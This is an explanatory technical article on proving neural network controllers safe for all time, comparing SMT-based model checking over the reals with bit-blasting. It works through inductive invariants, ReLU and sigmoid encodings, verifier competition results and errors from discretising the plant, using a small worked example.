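# Can SMT-based model checking over the reals prove neural network controllers safe for all time? A comparison with bit-blasting

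## The closed loop as a transition system, and what a proof for all time requires

A neural network controller is a neural network that controls a physical system. It takes measurements, such as a position, a speed or a drug concentration, and outputs a command, such as an acceleration or a dose. Testing a trained controller covers only the situations that somebody tried. The goal of formal verification is a mathematical proof that a model of the system never enters a dangerous state. In model checking, a branch of formal verification, a program searches for such a proof or for a run that reaches a dangerous state. Chip designers have used model checkers on circuits for decades.

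Neural controllers don't fit this tradition well, because engineers write the physics and the network in real numbers, while a hardware model checker works on bits. Either the proof method has to handle real arithmetic, or someone has to encode the whole system in bits first. Both approaches exist, and they differ in what they can prove and in what the proof is about.

### One step of the loop

The controller and the physical system, called the plant, form a closed loop because each one's output is the other's input. At each step of a digital controller, a sensor measures the plant's state, a computer evaluates the network on that measurement, and an actuator holds the resulting control value constant while the plant moves, until the next measurement. *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates* (2025) writes this loop as a small program that waits until the sampling period ends, picks a new control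 action, and repeats forever.

A cruise control benchmark in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of the scale. The report describes the results of a yearly friendly competition between verification tools for such loops. The benchmark's network has five layers of 20 neurons each and receives the set speed, the desired time gap, the car's own speed, the distance to the car ahead and the relative speed. Every 0.1 seconds it outputs a new acceleration command.

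For a proof, the loop becomes a transition system. Zhou and Tripakis (2023), in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, use the standard form: a list of state variables, a formula Init that is true of the possible initial states, and a formula Next that relates a state x to its possible successors x′. In a closed loop Next has two parts joined by "and":

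Next(x, x′): u = f(x) and Plant(x, u, x′)

Here f is the network and u is the control value. Since u depends only on the current x, it is not a state variable, and f(x) can replace it. Next is a relation and need not be a function, so it can model disturbances. In one of Zhou and Tripakis's test systems, an object moves across a plane by 0.1·c times the network's output, where c models noise and can take any value between 0.5 and 1. A proof must then cover every choice of c at every step.

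A third formula, Safe, is true of the acceptable states. A state is reachable if some run that begins in Init and follows Next arrives there after finitely many steps. Unbounded safety means that every reachable state satisfies Safe. (It concerns the sampling instants only. What the plant does between two samples is a matter of how one models the plant.)

A system with a single state variable is enough to show most of what can go right and wrong:

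- Plant: x′ = 2x + u
- Controller: u = −ReLU(3x − 1), a single neuron, where ReLU(z) = max(0, z)
- Init: 0 ≤ x ≤ 1/2
- Safe: −1/2 ≤ x ≤ 1

Without control the plant doubles its state at every step, so a start at 0.1 leads to 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and then 1.6, which is outside Safe. With control there are two cases. As long as 3x − 1 is at most zero, the neuron outputs zero and the plant doubles. Above x = 1/3 the control value is u = 1 − 3x, and 2x + 1 − 3x comes to 1 − x. The closed loop is therefore the map

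- x′ = 2x, if x ≤ 1/3
- x′ = 1 − x, if x > 1/3

and the two pieces meet at x = 1/3, where both give 2/3. The start at 0.1 now leads to 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.4, 0.6 and so on. The state never settles, which would annoy a control engineer, but Safe does not require it to settle.

### Fifty steps and the fifty-first

Most tools for neural control loops check safety only over a limited time. In the cruise control benchmark, the car ahead brakes suddenly, and the tools must show that the gap stays above a safe distance for the next 5 seconds, or 50 steps at one control action per 0.1 seconds. In another benchmark from the same competition, a cart on a spring carries a rotating weight, and the state must stay inside a box for 20 seconds, or 20 controller steps.

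The usual method for such questions is reachability analysis. A tool starts from the set of initial states, uses the network and the plant to compute a set that contains every state possible after one step, and repeats the process from that set. This can be fast. When Zhou and Tripakis ran the tool NNV on a plane-navigation problem with a network of two layers of 1,024 neurons, 50 steps took a few seconds.

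A result of this kind covers only steps 0 to 50, so the system could still fail at step 51. Suppose that Init in the one-variable loop also contained −2⁻⁵¹, which is about −0.0000000000000004. Negative states lie on the doubling piece of the map, so after k steps the state is −2ᵏ⁻⁵¹. At step 50 it is exactly −1/2, which is still in Safe, but at step 51 it is −1, which is not. A larger bound does not help, because for any number of steps N, a run that starts at −2⁻⁽ᴺ⁺¹⁾ stays in Safe for N steps and leaves it at the next one.

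The problem can be subtler in larger systems. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, point out that a policy can be robust at each step and still end in an unsafe state, because small errors add up over a long run. Most of the tools they list analyse one decision of the network at a time, without modelling the plant.

A reachability tool tends to lose precision the longer it runs. The sets it computes are over-approximations, which contain all the states that can occur and usually some that cannot, and the surplus from one step carries into the next. *Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026), a case study of a network that doses an antibiotic, gives this compounding as the reason such tools cannot guarantee safety for all time. Even within 50 steps, NNV and a second tool, JuliaReach, failed to verify safety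 in some of Zhou and Tripakis's trials because the computed sets had grown too large.

"Cannot" is slightly too strong, though. For the one-variable loop with its original Init, exact calculation shows that the initial interval from 0 to 1/2 maps onto the interval from 0 to 2/3, which then maps onto itself. No later step can add a new state, so two steps of calculation are enough to settle which states the loop can ever reach. The proof depends on finding a set and checking that the loop cannot leave it, not on the number of steps calculated.

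### Inductive invariants

Such a set is an inductive invariant. Written as a formula Inv over the state, it must satisfy three conditions, for all x and x′:

- Init(x) ⇒ Inv(x)
- Inv(x) ∧ Next(x, x′) ⇒ Inv(x′)
- Inv(x) ⇒ Safe(x)

The invariant Inv contains the initial states, no single step leads out of it, and it lies inside the safe states. By ordinary induction on the number of steps, every run stays inside Inv and is therefore safe for all time. The method is attractive because it reduces a claim about infinitely many steps to three conditions that each involve at most one step.

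The invariant in the antibiotic case study is that if the drug concentration c is at or below the toxic limit when the network chooses a dose, then c plus the peak concentration from that dose is also at or below the limit. Sirman and colleagues prove that this property of a single decision implies safety after any number of doses, provided that each dose peaks before the next is given. They do the induction in Rocq, a program for writing and checking mathematical proofs, and use an automatic network verifier to check the remaining claim about the network's output.

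In that system the safety limit itself serves as the invariant, but this doesn't always work. In the one-variable loop, Safe contains the initial states and trivially lies inside itself, but it fails the condition about steps because the state −0.3 is in Safe and its successor, −0.6, is not. The same happens to every state from −1/2 up to, but not including, −1/4. The loop is still safe, since no run from Init reaches −0.3. Verification researchers call such a state a counterexample to induction. It rules out the proposed invariant but doesn't show that the system is unsafe.

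A smaller set works. Let Inv be 0 ≤ x ≤ 1. States from 0 to 1/3 double, so they land between 0 and 2/3. States above 1/3 and up to 1 go to 1 − x, which is at least 0 and less than 2/3. Every state in Inv therefore maps into the interval from 0 to 2/3, which lies inside Inv. Inv also contains Init and lies inside Safe, which completes the proof.

Any interval from 0 to b works as the invariant if b is between 2/3 and 1. The lower end must be exactly 0, because every negative state doubles until it leaves Safe, so no invariant can include one. A rounding error that turned a 0 into a tiny negative number would void the argument.

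The invariant was easy to guess here, but in general it is not. *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference* (2020) notes that automatically discovering a sufficient invariant is typically undecidable, so no algorithm succeeds on every system. A common approach is to search only among formulas of a certain shape, such as intervals. Hardware and software verification offers two more sophisticated algorithms. k-induction assumes k safe steps in a row instead of one, and IC3/PDR builds an invariant from many small lemmas. Both need a program that can answer individual questions about the loop, possibly thousands of them.

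### Solvers, real numbers and bits

That program is an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver. *The SMT-LIB Standard* (Barrett, Fontaine and Tinelli, 2026) defines the task as deciding whether a formula can be true when a background theory, such as the arithmetic of the real numbers, fixes what its symbols mean. A proof needs formulas that are always true, and a formula is always true exactly when its negation has no solution. To check that no step leads out of 0 ≤ x ≤ 1, one therefore has the solver search for numbers x, u and x′ with 0 ≤ x ≤ 1, u = −ReLU(3x − 1), x′ = 2x + u, and either x′ < 0 or x′ > 1. The solver combines a search through the cases (the neuron is on or off, and x′ < 0 or x′ > 1) with a procedure that tests whether the inequalities of each case have a common solution. All four cases are contradictory, so the solver returns "unsatisfiable" and the condition holds.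 The same check for Safe fails, and the solver returns a counterexample such as x = −0.3 and x′ = −0.6.

The difficulty of such a question depends on the arithmetic it uses. Linear real arithmetic (LRA) allows real variables, addition, comparison and multiplication by constants. SMT-LIB, the common standard for these solvers, requires the constants to be concrete numbers, so 3x is permitted and x·y is not. The one-variable loop is in LRA. Nonlinear real arithmetic (NRA) also allows multiplication of variables by each other. The cruise control benchmark needs NRA because air drag grows with the square of the speed. Barrett and colleagues remark that the narrower the language, the faster the solver one can build for it, even where an algorithm exists for the wider language.

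A bit-vector of width m is a row of m zeros and ones, and the standard defines its addition and multiplication modulo 2ᵐ, as on a processor. At width 8, doubling 150 gives 300 − 256 = 44. Fixed-point arithmetic represents fractions by treating the integer as a multiple of a fixed unit, such as 1/256. A quantised network is one whose weights and operations use such fixed-width integers.

Bit-blasting is the standard way to solve bit-vector formulas. It turns every bit of every number into a true-or-false variable and every arithmetic operation into the logic circuit that computes it. The result goes to a SAT solver, a program that decides whether a formula over such variables has a solution. Niemetz, Preiner and Zohar (2024), in *Scalable Bit-Blasting with Abstractions*, call the method surprisingly efficient, since good SAT solvers can often handle millions of variables, but report that it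 performs poorly on arithmetic at widths as low as 32 bits. Multiplication causes most of the difficulty. Brain (2021), in *Further Steps Down The Wrong Path*, counts the clauses, the elementary constraints that a SAT solver receives. Adding two n-bit numbers takes 14n clauses, or 448 at 32 bits. Multiplying two 32-bit variables by the schoolbook method takes 16,960. Multiplying by a constant takes far fewer. In the one-variable loop, 2x is a shift of the bits, which needs no clauses, and 3x is a shift and one addition.

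There are two routes to a proof for all time. One keeps Init, Next and Safe as constraints over the reals and runs k-induction or IC3/PDR on top of an SMT solver. The other rounds the state, the network's weights and the plant to fixed-width integers, turns Next into a circuit, and gives the circuit to a hardware model checker. SMT solvers bit-blast as well. *Bounded Model Checking of RISC-V Machine Code* (2025) lists Z3 and Bitwuzla, two leading solvers, among the programs that do it whenever a formula is about bit-vectors. The two routes differ in their models. A loop whose state fits into 16 bits has 65,536 states, so its set of reachable states must eventually stop growing, whereas a loop over the reals has infinitely many states and its reachable set may grow forever.

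## Writing the neural network as arithmetic constraints

Model checking over the reals starts with the equation u = f(x) inside Next. The network f must be written as constraints that an SMT solver can combine with the rest of the formula. This translation is exact for ReLU networks. For networks with smooth activation functions, no known exact method always terminates, so tools use approximations.

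### An exact formula for a ReLU network

A neuron first multiplies the values from the previous layer by fixed weights and adds a constant, the bias. Linear real arithmetic allows this because the weights are numbers and not variables. Then the neuron applies ReLU. If z is the result of the first operation and y is the neuron's output, the second operation is

(z ≤ 0 and y = 0) or (z ≥ 0 and y = z)

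One such constraint per neuron, together with the weighted sums, describes f exactly. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar formula to show that ReLU adds nothing to what linear arithmetic can already express. The printed formula mistakenly requires that y = z exactly when z > 0 and that y = 0 exactly when z ≤ 0, which is contradictory at z = 0. The error does not affect the theorem, but a tool that copied the formula would exclude the state x = 1/3 from the one-variable loop and could never report a violation there.

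The weights have to be rational numbers, and stored weights always are, because a finite floating-point number is an integer times a power of two. In single precision, for instance, the weight 0.1 is stored as exactly 13,421,773/2²⁷, or about 0.1000000015, and a solver can use that fraction directly. The formula exactly represents the mathematical function that the stored weights define, but a processor rounds as it evaluates the network, so its output can differ slightly.

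### One neuron, two encodings

The neuron in the one-variable loop has z = 3x − 1, and the next state is x′ = 2x − y. Suppose x lies between 0 and 1, so z lies between −1 and 2, and we want to show that x′ never exceeds 2/3. With the formula above, a solver checks two cases: x ≤ 1/3 with y = 0, and x ≥ 1/3 with y = 3x − 1. These give the two pieces of the map, x′ = 2x and x′ = 1 − x, and neither exceeds 2/3.

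The other common encoding is for mixed-integer solvers, which optimise under linear constraints when some of the variables must be whole numbers. It replaces the "or" with a variable a that is either 0 (off) or 1 (on). If L and U are known bounds with L ≤ z ≤ U, L negative and U positive, the neuron becomes four inequalities:

- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ z
- y ≤ U·a
- y ≤ z − L·(1 − a)

Engineers call this a big-M encoding, after the large constant M that often replaces the bounds. In the example, L = −1 and U = 2, so the last two lines read y ≤ 2a and y ≤ z + 1 − a. When x = 0.5, z = 0.5. Setting a = 0 would force y ≤ 0 and contradict y ≥ 0.5, so a must be 1, which gives y = 0.5. When x = 0.2, z = −0.4. Setting a = 1 would force y ≤ −0.4 and contradict y ≥ 0, so a must be 0, which gives y = 0.

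The bounds have to be correct. With U = 1, the encoding would exclude x = 1, where the neuron outputs 2, and a proof could miss a real violation. The bounds should also be tight, because a mixed-integer solver begins by letting the variable a take any value from 0 to 1. The four inequalities then reduce to a triangle: y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y ≤ 2(z + 1)/3. At z = 0, where the true output is 0, the triangle allows outputs up to 2/3. With loose bounds of −100 and 100, it would allow outputs up to 50.

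The triangle is precise enough to prove the loop's invariant. Since z + 1 = 3x, its upper side is y ≤ 2x, which gives x′ ≥ 0. Adding two thirds of y ≥ z to one third of y ≥ 0 gives y ≥ 2x − 2/3, so x′ ≤ 2/3. These bounds prove, without a case split, that no step leaves the interval from 0 to 1.

Other questions, such as which states a step leaves unchanged, require splitting the neuron into on and off cases. The correct answers to this one are 0 and 1/2. Without the split, the triangle also admits the false solution x = 1/4 with y = 1/4, where the real neuron outputs 0.

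### Up to 2ⁿ pieces

Once every neuron is fixed as on or off, the network's output is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. If n neurons are undecided, there are 2ⁿ patterns of on and off, so the network has up to 2ⁿ linear pieces. For the cruise control network, which has 100 neurons, that is up to about 10³⁰ pieces.

Many of the patterns are usually impossible. Each time we apply the map of the one-variable loop, we add one copy of the neuron. Between 0 and 1, one step has two linear pieces, two steps have four, and three steps have six, although three neurons could in principle produce eight.

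For some networks, however, the patterns are a real obstacle. Isac and colleagues recall that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm handles every case in polynomial time. (For quantised networks the problem can be harder still.) A benchmark in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) turns 3-SAT logic puzzles into networks with one hidden layer. For the clause "p or q or not r", with each variable 0 or 1, ReLU(r − p − q) is 1 when the clause is false and 0 when it is true. Extra neurons reject inputs strictly between 0 and 1. Anyone who could verify all ReLU networks quickly could therefore solve all such puzzles quickly.

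Most practical queries are tractable because bounds on z often determine in advance whether a neuron is on or off. If x lies between 0 and 0.3, then z = 3x − 1 lies between −1 and −0.1, so the neuron is always off and the solver can replace its constraint with y = 0. If x lies between 0.4 and 1, the neuron is always on. Each neuron fixed this way halves the number of on/off patterns.

This helps less with invariants than with the queries that dominate the field. Those queries typically check whether tiny changes to one image can change a classifier's answer, and many neurons never switch over such a small region. But an inductive invariant has to hold for every state inside it. According to the description of cersyve, a competition benchmark about control systems, its properties must hold across the entire state space, whereas most other benchmarks cover small neighbourhoods or part of the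 space.

### Solvers built for networks

Reluplex, which Katz, Barrett and colleagues published in 2017, was an early solver to handle ReLU constraints directly. It extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for linear inequalities. It can temporarily violate the ReLU relation between a neuron's z and y and repair it later, and it splits into cases only when the repairs fail. Its main test was ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has five inputs and 300 ReLUs. In the original tests, verification took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished.

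Marabou started as a reimplementation of Reluplex, and *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes how much has changed since. The tool now adds a variable for the difference y − z in advance, so switching a neuron on or off only changes a bound and adds no equation. In the paper's measurements, this cut the simplex engine's running time by more than half. A newer procedure has also replaced Reluplex itself. It adds up the current solution's violations of the ReLU constraints, tries to reduce that total to zero, and splits on the neuron that affects the total most. After every split, Marabou recomputes bounds layer by layer and passes them back to the search.

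The tools that now win competitions rely mainly on those bounds. The crudest method computes them with intervals. In the one-variable loop, 2x lies between 0 and 2 and so does y, so x′ = 2x − y lies between −2 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to be useful, because the calculation ignores the fact that x and y vary together.

Linear bound propagation keeps the connection. For any slope α between 0 and 1, ReLU(z) is at least αz, so

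x′ ≤ 2x − α(3x − 1) = (2 − 3α)x + α

With α = 0 this proves only that x′ ≤ 2. With α = 1 it proves x′ ≤ 1, and with α = 2/3 the x cancels and the bound is 2/3, the true maximum. The verifier α,β-CROWN optimises its bounds by gradient ascent, which suits graphics processors (GPUs). If the bounds are still too loose, it uses branch and bound, which splits the problem in two, usually at a neuron or an input range, and bounds each half separately.

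α,β-CROWN took first place in 2024, 2025 and 2026. Marabou was third in the 2024 edition, according to Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024), in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*, and is not among the ranked tools of the two later years. The 2026 results of the top five in the main track were:

| Tool | All queries solved (of 3,373) | ACAS Xu (of 186) | cersyve (of 12) | Wrong results or missing counterexamples |
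|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 186 | 12 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 3,108 | 186 | 12 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 2,679 | 186 | 11 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 183 | 12 | 94 |
| NNV | 1,991 | 177 | 5 | 0 |

Each ACAS Xu query had a time limit of 116 seconds. Better hardware explains some, but hardly all, of the progress since 2017. Vibecheck is a newcomer that its developers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

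The cersyve column is the most relevant to closed loops. Each of its networks combines a controller, the plant's dynamics and a candidate safety certificate. The tools must check two of the three conditions for an inductive invariant, namely that all certified states are safe and that no step leads out of them. Six of the twelve certificates passed and six failed. So current network verifiers can check invariants, at least for systems with two to six state variables and networks of a few thousand parameters. However, they do not find the invariant themselves, and the plant's dynamics must be expressed as part of the network.

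The last column matters because an exact encoding doesn't guarantee an exact solver, so a solver's result may not be a proof. α,β-CROWN computes in 32-bit or 64-bit floating-point arithmetic. PyRAT accounts for rounding errors when it runs on an ordinary processor. In the 2024 competition, Marabou passed its queries about one set of image networks to the commercial optimiser Gurobi. Brix and colleagues credit the α,β-CROWN team with discovering that Gurobi could report "infeasible", meaning that no counterexample exists, on benchmarks where counterexamples were expected.

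Marabou can also produce a certificate that a separate program checks, though only with some of its features switched on. The core of the certificate is a set of multipliers that combine the inequalities into a contradiction. The weights 2/3 and 1/3 in the proof of x′ ≤ 2/3 are multipliers of the same kind, and a reader can check them by hand.

### Why a general solver falls behind

Z3 accepts the same formula and, given enough time, will answer any single query about a ReLU network. It is slow because the formula is a long list of inequalities and alternatives that doesn't mark the network's layers, so Z3 does not carry linear bounds through the network as the specialised tools do. Instead, it tentatively sets some neurons to on or off, runs the simplex method, and after a contradiction records which choices conflicted. If each record excludes only a few on/off patterns, the search can take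 a very long time. Z3 also calculates with exact fractions, which makes its answers more trustworthy but can make the numbers very long.

The general design of an SMT solver does not seem to be the obstacle. NeuralSAT has the same general design as Z3, except that its procedure for testing each case uses bounds on the network. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that NeuralSAT came second that year.

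However, a network verifier is not a full replacement for Z3. It checks properties of networks, while k-induction and IC3/PDR need queries that combine the network, the plant and a changing set of lemmas. Zhou and Tripakis found that Z3 timed out on such combined formulas.

### Sigmoid, tanh and Tarski's problem

Many controllers use smooth activation functions instead of ReLU. The sigmoid, σ(z) = eᶻ/(eᶻ + 1), rises from 0 to 1 in an S-shape. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, has the same shape between −1 and 1, since tanh(z) = 2σ(2z) − 1. Neither has linear pieces, so splitting into linear cases cannot represent them exactly.

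The sigmoid y = σ(z) can be written exactly as the constraint (E + 1)·y = E, where E = eᶻ. Multiplying E by y makes the constraint nonlinear, but the logician Alfred Tarski proved that an algorithm can decide every statement about real numbers with addition and multiplication. The difficulty is the exponential function, because no one knows whether such an algorithm exists when statements can also include it. Tarski posed this question, and it has been open since the 1950s.

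One difficulty is recognising when two expressions are equal. Calculating exponentials to more and more digits will eventually show that two expressions differ if they do, but it can never prove that they are equal. Schanuel's conjecture, a central unproved statement in number theory, would limit when such equalities can occur. It states that for any n numbers that are linearly independent over the rationals, at least n of the 2n numbers formed by these and their exponentials are algebraically independent, meaning that no nontrivial polynomial equation with rational coefficients connects them. Macintyre and Wilkie showed in the 1990s that if the conjecture is true, the algorithm Tarski sought exists.

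Nobody has proved the result of Macintyre and Wilkie without assuming Schanuel's conjecture. Berarducci and Gallinaro (2026), in *On the elementary theory of the real exponential field*, found a new route to the result, but they too assume the conjecture. *Tameness and Complexity in Quantum Field Theory and Gravity* (2026), from September, still lists Tarski's question as a conjecture. In November, D'Aquino and Eterović (2026), in *Revisiting the conjectures of Shapiro and Schanuel*, also had to assume Schanuel's conjecture.

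Isac and colleagues connect this question to neural networks in both directions. One direction is straightforward: an algorithm for real arithmetic with exponentials would also verify sigmoid and tanh networks, because one can replace each activation with a constraint like the one above. For the converse, they show that a verifier for networks could decide statements about exponentials. The key is to build a logarithm out of activation functions. For x between 0 and 1,

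ln x = σ⁻¹(x) − 2·tanh⁻¹(x) + ln(1 + x)

At x = 0.5 the three terms are 0, −1.0986 and 0.4055, which add up to −0.6931, the logarithm of 0.5. Logarithms make multiplication possible, because ln(ab) = ln a + ln b, and from there one can reconstruct enough of the exponential function to apply a theorem of Macintyre and Wilkie.

The last term of the formula comes from a third, uncommon activation function, NLReLU, defined as ln(ReLU(x) + 1). The abstract's reference to a set of functions "including Sigmoid and tanh" is accurate but easy to misread, because the proof establishes less for networks with only sigmoid, tanh and ReLU. For these networks, it shows that a positive answer to Tarski's question would be enough for an algorithm to exist, but an algorithm might exist even if the answer were negative. Isac and colleagues also cite an earlier result that an algorithm does exist for sigmoid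 networks with a single hidden layer.

### Enclosing the curve

In practice a tool doesn't need the exact curve if the system is safe with some room to spare. It can enclose the sigmoid between straight lines. For z between 1 and 2, for example,

0.582 + 0.149z ≤ σ(z) ≤ 0.595 + 0.149z

and the solver may choose any y in this strip, which is 0.013 high. More strips of this kind cover the rest of the curve. The result is an over-approximation in linear real arithmetic, so a proof of safety carries over to the real network. A counterexample may not carry over, because its y may lie in the strip but off the curve.

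A more precise approximation needs more cases. Strips of width 1 from −8 to 8 give 16 cases per neuron, against two for a ReLU, and each strip needs a height of at most about 0.012 before the coefficients are rounded. Halving the width cuts the height to about a quarter but doubles the number of cases to 32. A network of 100 neurons then has up to 32¹⁰⁰, or 2⁵⁰⁰, combinations, compared with 2¹⁰⁰ for ReLU. Bounds on z reduce this number, as they do for ReLU. For example, a neuron whose input stays between 1.2 and 1.8 needs only one strip of width 1.

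Marabou avoids a fine grid by refining only where necessary. It first solves the query with a coarse enclosure. If the solution lies off the curve, it adds constraints that exclude that solution and solves the query again. This often saves work, but the process is not always guaranteed to end.

In a closed loop, the height of the strips makes the control value uncertain, and the solver must treat that uncertainty as a disturbance that can occur at every step. If a neuron's output enters the control value with a weight of 5, a strip 0.013 high leaves the control value uncertain by up to 0.065. Many invariants can tolerate this, but the one-variable loop's invariant could not, because its lower end must be exactly 0. At x = 0, an enclosure that also allowed a control value of −0.001 would let a run fall below that bound.

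## Writing the physical system as arithmetic constraints

The other part of Next is Plant(x, u, x′), which relates the state at one sample to the state at the next. Physics rarely comes in this form. It comes as differential equations, which give the rate at which each quantity changes at every instant, while the solver needs the result of following those rates for a whole sampling period T. A few plants have an exact formula for that result. For the others one has to bound it, and some published verification work leaves the bound out. (Below, dx/dt is a rate of change, and x′ is still the state at the next sample.)

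### Plants with a linear step

The easiest plant is the double integrator, an object on a line whose acceleration is the control value u. Its position p and velocity v obey dp/dt = v and dv/dt = u. With u constant during the period, the next sample is exactly

- p′ = p + Tv + T²u/2
- v′ = v + Tu

With T = 0.1, the first line becomes p′ = p + 0.1v + 0.005u, which is linear real arithmetic. If the computer's timing varied, T would be a variable and the term Tv would make the formula nonlinear.

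The next plant is a decay, dx/dt = −x, which describes a drug that the body removes at a rate proportional to its concentration. The exact step, x′ = e^(−T)·x, is again multiplication by a constant, but linear solvers calculate with rational numbers, and e^(−T) is irrational for every nonzero rational T. *Satisfiability Modulo Transcendental Functions via Incremental Linearization* (Cimatti, Griggio and colleagues, 2018) cites Hermite's proof of this as an example of why such functions are awkward for solvers.

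The way out is to enclose the constant. For T = 0.1 it is 0.904837..., so for x ≥ 0

0.90483x ≤ x′ ≤ 0.90484x

and for negative x the two bounds swap places. Like the strips around a sigmoid, this is an over-approximation, but it loses very little precision. At x = 1 the gap is 0.00001, and more digits would shrink it further. At x = 0 the gap disappears, so even an invariant whose lower end is exactly 0 survives this enclosure.

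The same approach works for every plant whose rates of change are linear in the state and the control u. The next state is a weighted sum of the current state and u, usually with irrational weights. In a spacecraft docking benchmark, for instance, the weights contain the sine and cosine of 0.001027·T. Computing the weights once and enclosing them in intervals keeps the constraints in linear arithmetic.

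### Proofs about a simulator

Nonlinear plants are harder to write as constraints. A pendulum benchmark in the same family has dθ/dt = ω and dω/dt = 2 sin θ + 8u, where θ is the angle and ω the angular velocity. No formula built from elementary functions gives the angle 0.05 seconds later, and most nonlinear differential equations have no closed-form solution at all.

Engineers simulate such systems with numerical formulas. The simplest is Euler's method, which takes the rate F(x, u) at the start of the period and applies it throughout:

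x′ = x + T·F(x, u)

For the pendulum with T = 0.05, this gives θ′ = θ + 0.05ω and ω′ = ω + 0.1 sin θ + 0.4u. Runge–Kutta methods are much more accurate because they average the rate at several points within the step. Both formulas are easy to give to a solver, but neither is an over-approximation, because the plant's true next state usually differs from the one the formula gives. A proof that uses either formula therefore applies to the simulator, not to the plant.

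A small example shows how badly this can go. Take the unstable plant dx/dt = x + u with T = 0.1, the controller u = −20.5x, and −1 ≤ x ≤ 1 as the safe set. Euler's method gives x′ = 1.1x + 0.1u, which comes to −0.95x. Every step shrinks the state, so the safe set is itself an inductive invariant and the proof is finished. The exact step, however, is

x′ = e^0.1·x + (e^0.1 − 1)·u ≈ 1.1052x + 0.1052u ≈ −1.051x

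and a run from x = 1 is at −1.05 one step later. After 14 steps it has passed 2. The solver made no mistake, and the plant is unsafe anyway. The classical Runge–Kutta method would give the right verdict here, because its value for e^0.1 is off by only about 0.00000008. It would still fail for some controller closer to the stability limit, which lies at a gain of about 20.02.

The error can also make a good controller appear to fail. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) compares six verification tools on benchmarks from the yearly competition. Following the organisers' guidelines, it replaces every plant by its Euler map and checks safety only at the steps. In two of the benchmarks, the cart with the rotating weight has to reach a goal region within 5 seconds, or ten steps of 0.5 seconds, and the paper lists both specifications as false. But an Euler step of this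 length multiplies the amplitude of an undamped oscillation by √1.25, which makes it three times as large after ten steps. A real spring's oscillation does not grow this way, and the weight is too weakly coupled to the cart to matter much. So the verdict may be due more to the step size than to the controller.

Akinwande and colleagues point out that results in continuous time do not automatically transfer to the discretised loop, which behaves differently. One of the tools, CROWN-Reach, normally encloses everything the plant does during a step, and they had to remove that part of its code so that all the tools would analyse the same map. This is fair as a comparison of algorithms, and the times are impressive. Their own tool, CLIPPER, certifies 50 steps of the cruise control benchmark in half a second, but the certificate applies only to the Euler map.

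### Putting the error back

Euler's method becomes sound once the constraint includes its error. By Taylor's theorem, the exact next state is

x′ = x + T·F(x, u) + (T²/2)·a

where a is the second derivative of the state at some unknown moment during the step. If a lies between known bounds, the solver can treat the last term as a disturbance. The definition in *Closing the Loop* even has a place for it, a set E of perturbations that act at every step, although in most of the benchmarks E contains only zero.

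Bounding a looks circular, because one has to know where the state goes during the step before one has calculated the step. The standard solution is to guess and check. Take the decay again, starting at x = 1 with T = 0.1:

1. Guess that x stays between 0.8 and 1.1 throughout the step.
2. Then the rate −x lies between −1.1 and −0.8, so within 0.1 time units x falls by at most 0.11.
3. So x stays between 0.89 and 1. This range lies inside the guess, and a theorem of Picard and Lindelöf then guarantees that the true solution exists and stays there.
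4. The second derivative of x is x itself, so a lies between 0.89 and 1, and x′ lies between 0.90445 and 0.905.

The true value, 0.904837, is inside the interval. If the check in step 3 fails, one tries again with a larger guess or a shorter step. *Monitoring Bounded LTL Properties Using Interval Analysis* (2015) describes two programs, CAPD and VNODE, that perform this check automatically at every step. They also use more terms of the Taylor series, which gives much narrower intervals.

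Some neural verification work does account for the discretisation error. *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2026) uses Euler's method but tightens the safety conditions by a bound on this error. However, its plant model is itself a neural network trained on samples, and the bound on the model's error starts from the largest error in the data, so the guarantee depends on assumptions about the states between the data points.

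A shorter control period T doesn't necessarily make verification easier. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak, 2024) discusses earlier results for an aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera. Running the controller more often usually improves control, but here it shrank the region that the tools could verify, because each step adds some error and a given time span takes more steps. An inductive invariant avoids this accumulation because its proof covers only one step, but the proof must still account for that step's error. Near the edge of the invariant, the distance that the controller moves the state inwards is roughly proportional to T, while the Euler error is proportional to T², so a shorter step makes the Euler error easier to tolerate. It doesn't help with uncertainty about the network's output, because the effect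 of that uncertainty on the state also shrinks in proportion to T.

(Differential dynamic logic avoids the step formula by proving properties from the differential equations themselves.)

### Between two samples

A model checker that tests Safe only at the samples can miss a collision, even when the step formula is exact. Let p be the distance to a wall in the double integrator, and start with p = 0.1, v = −1 and u = 2. With T = 1, the formula gives p′ = 0.1 − 1 + 1 = 0.1, so the object is safe at both samples. Between them, its position is 0.1 − t + t², which falls to −0.15 at t = 0.5. The object is inside the wall for 0.77 seconds.

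For this plant, a safety margin fixes the problem. During a step, the position never falls below the lower of its two sampled values by more than |u|T²/8. Here this bound is 2/8 = 0.25, which is exactly the drop from 0.1 to −0.15. If |u| never exceeds 2, requiring p ≥ 0.25 at every sample is enough, and the constraints remain linear. The margin shrinks with the square of the period, so at T = 0.1 it is 0.0025.

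One can also make time a variable and have the solver search for a violation, which is a t between 0 and T with p + tv + t²u/2 < 0. This needs no margin and raises no false alarms, but the constraint is nonlinear because t multiplies v and u. For plants without a formula for p at time t, one can instead use the range from step 3 of the guess-and-check procedure, since it covers the whole time step.

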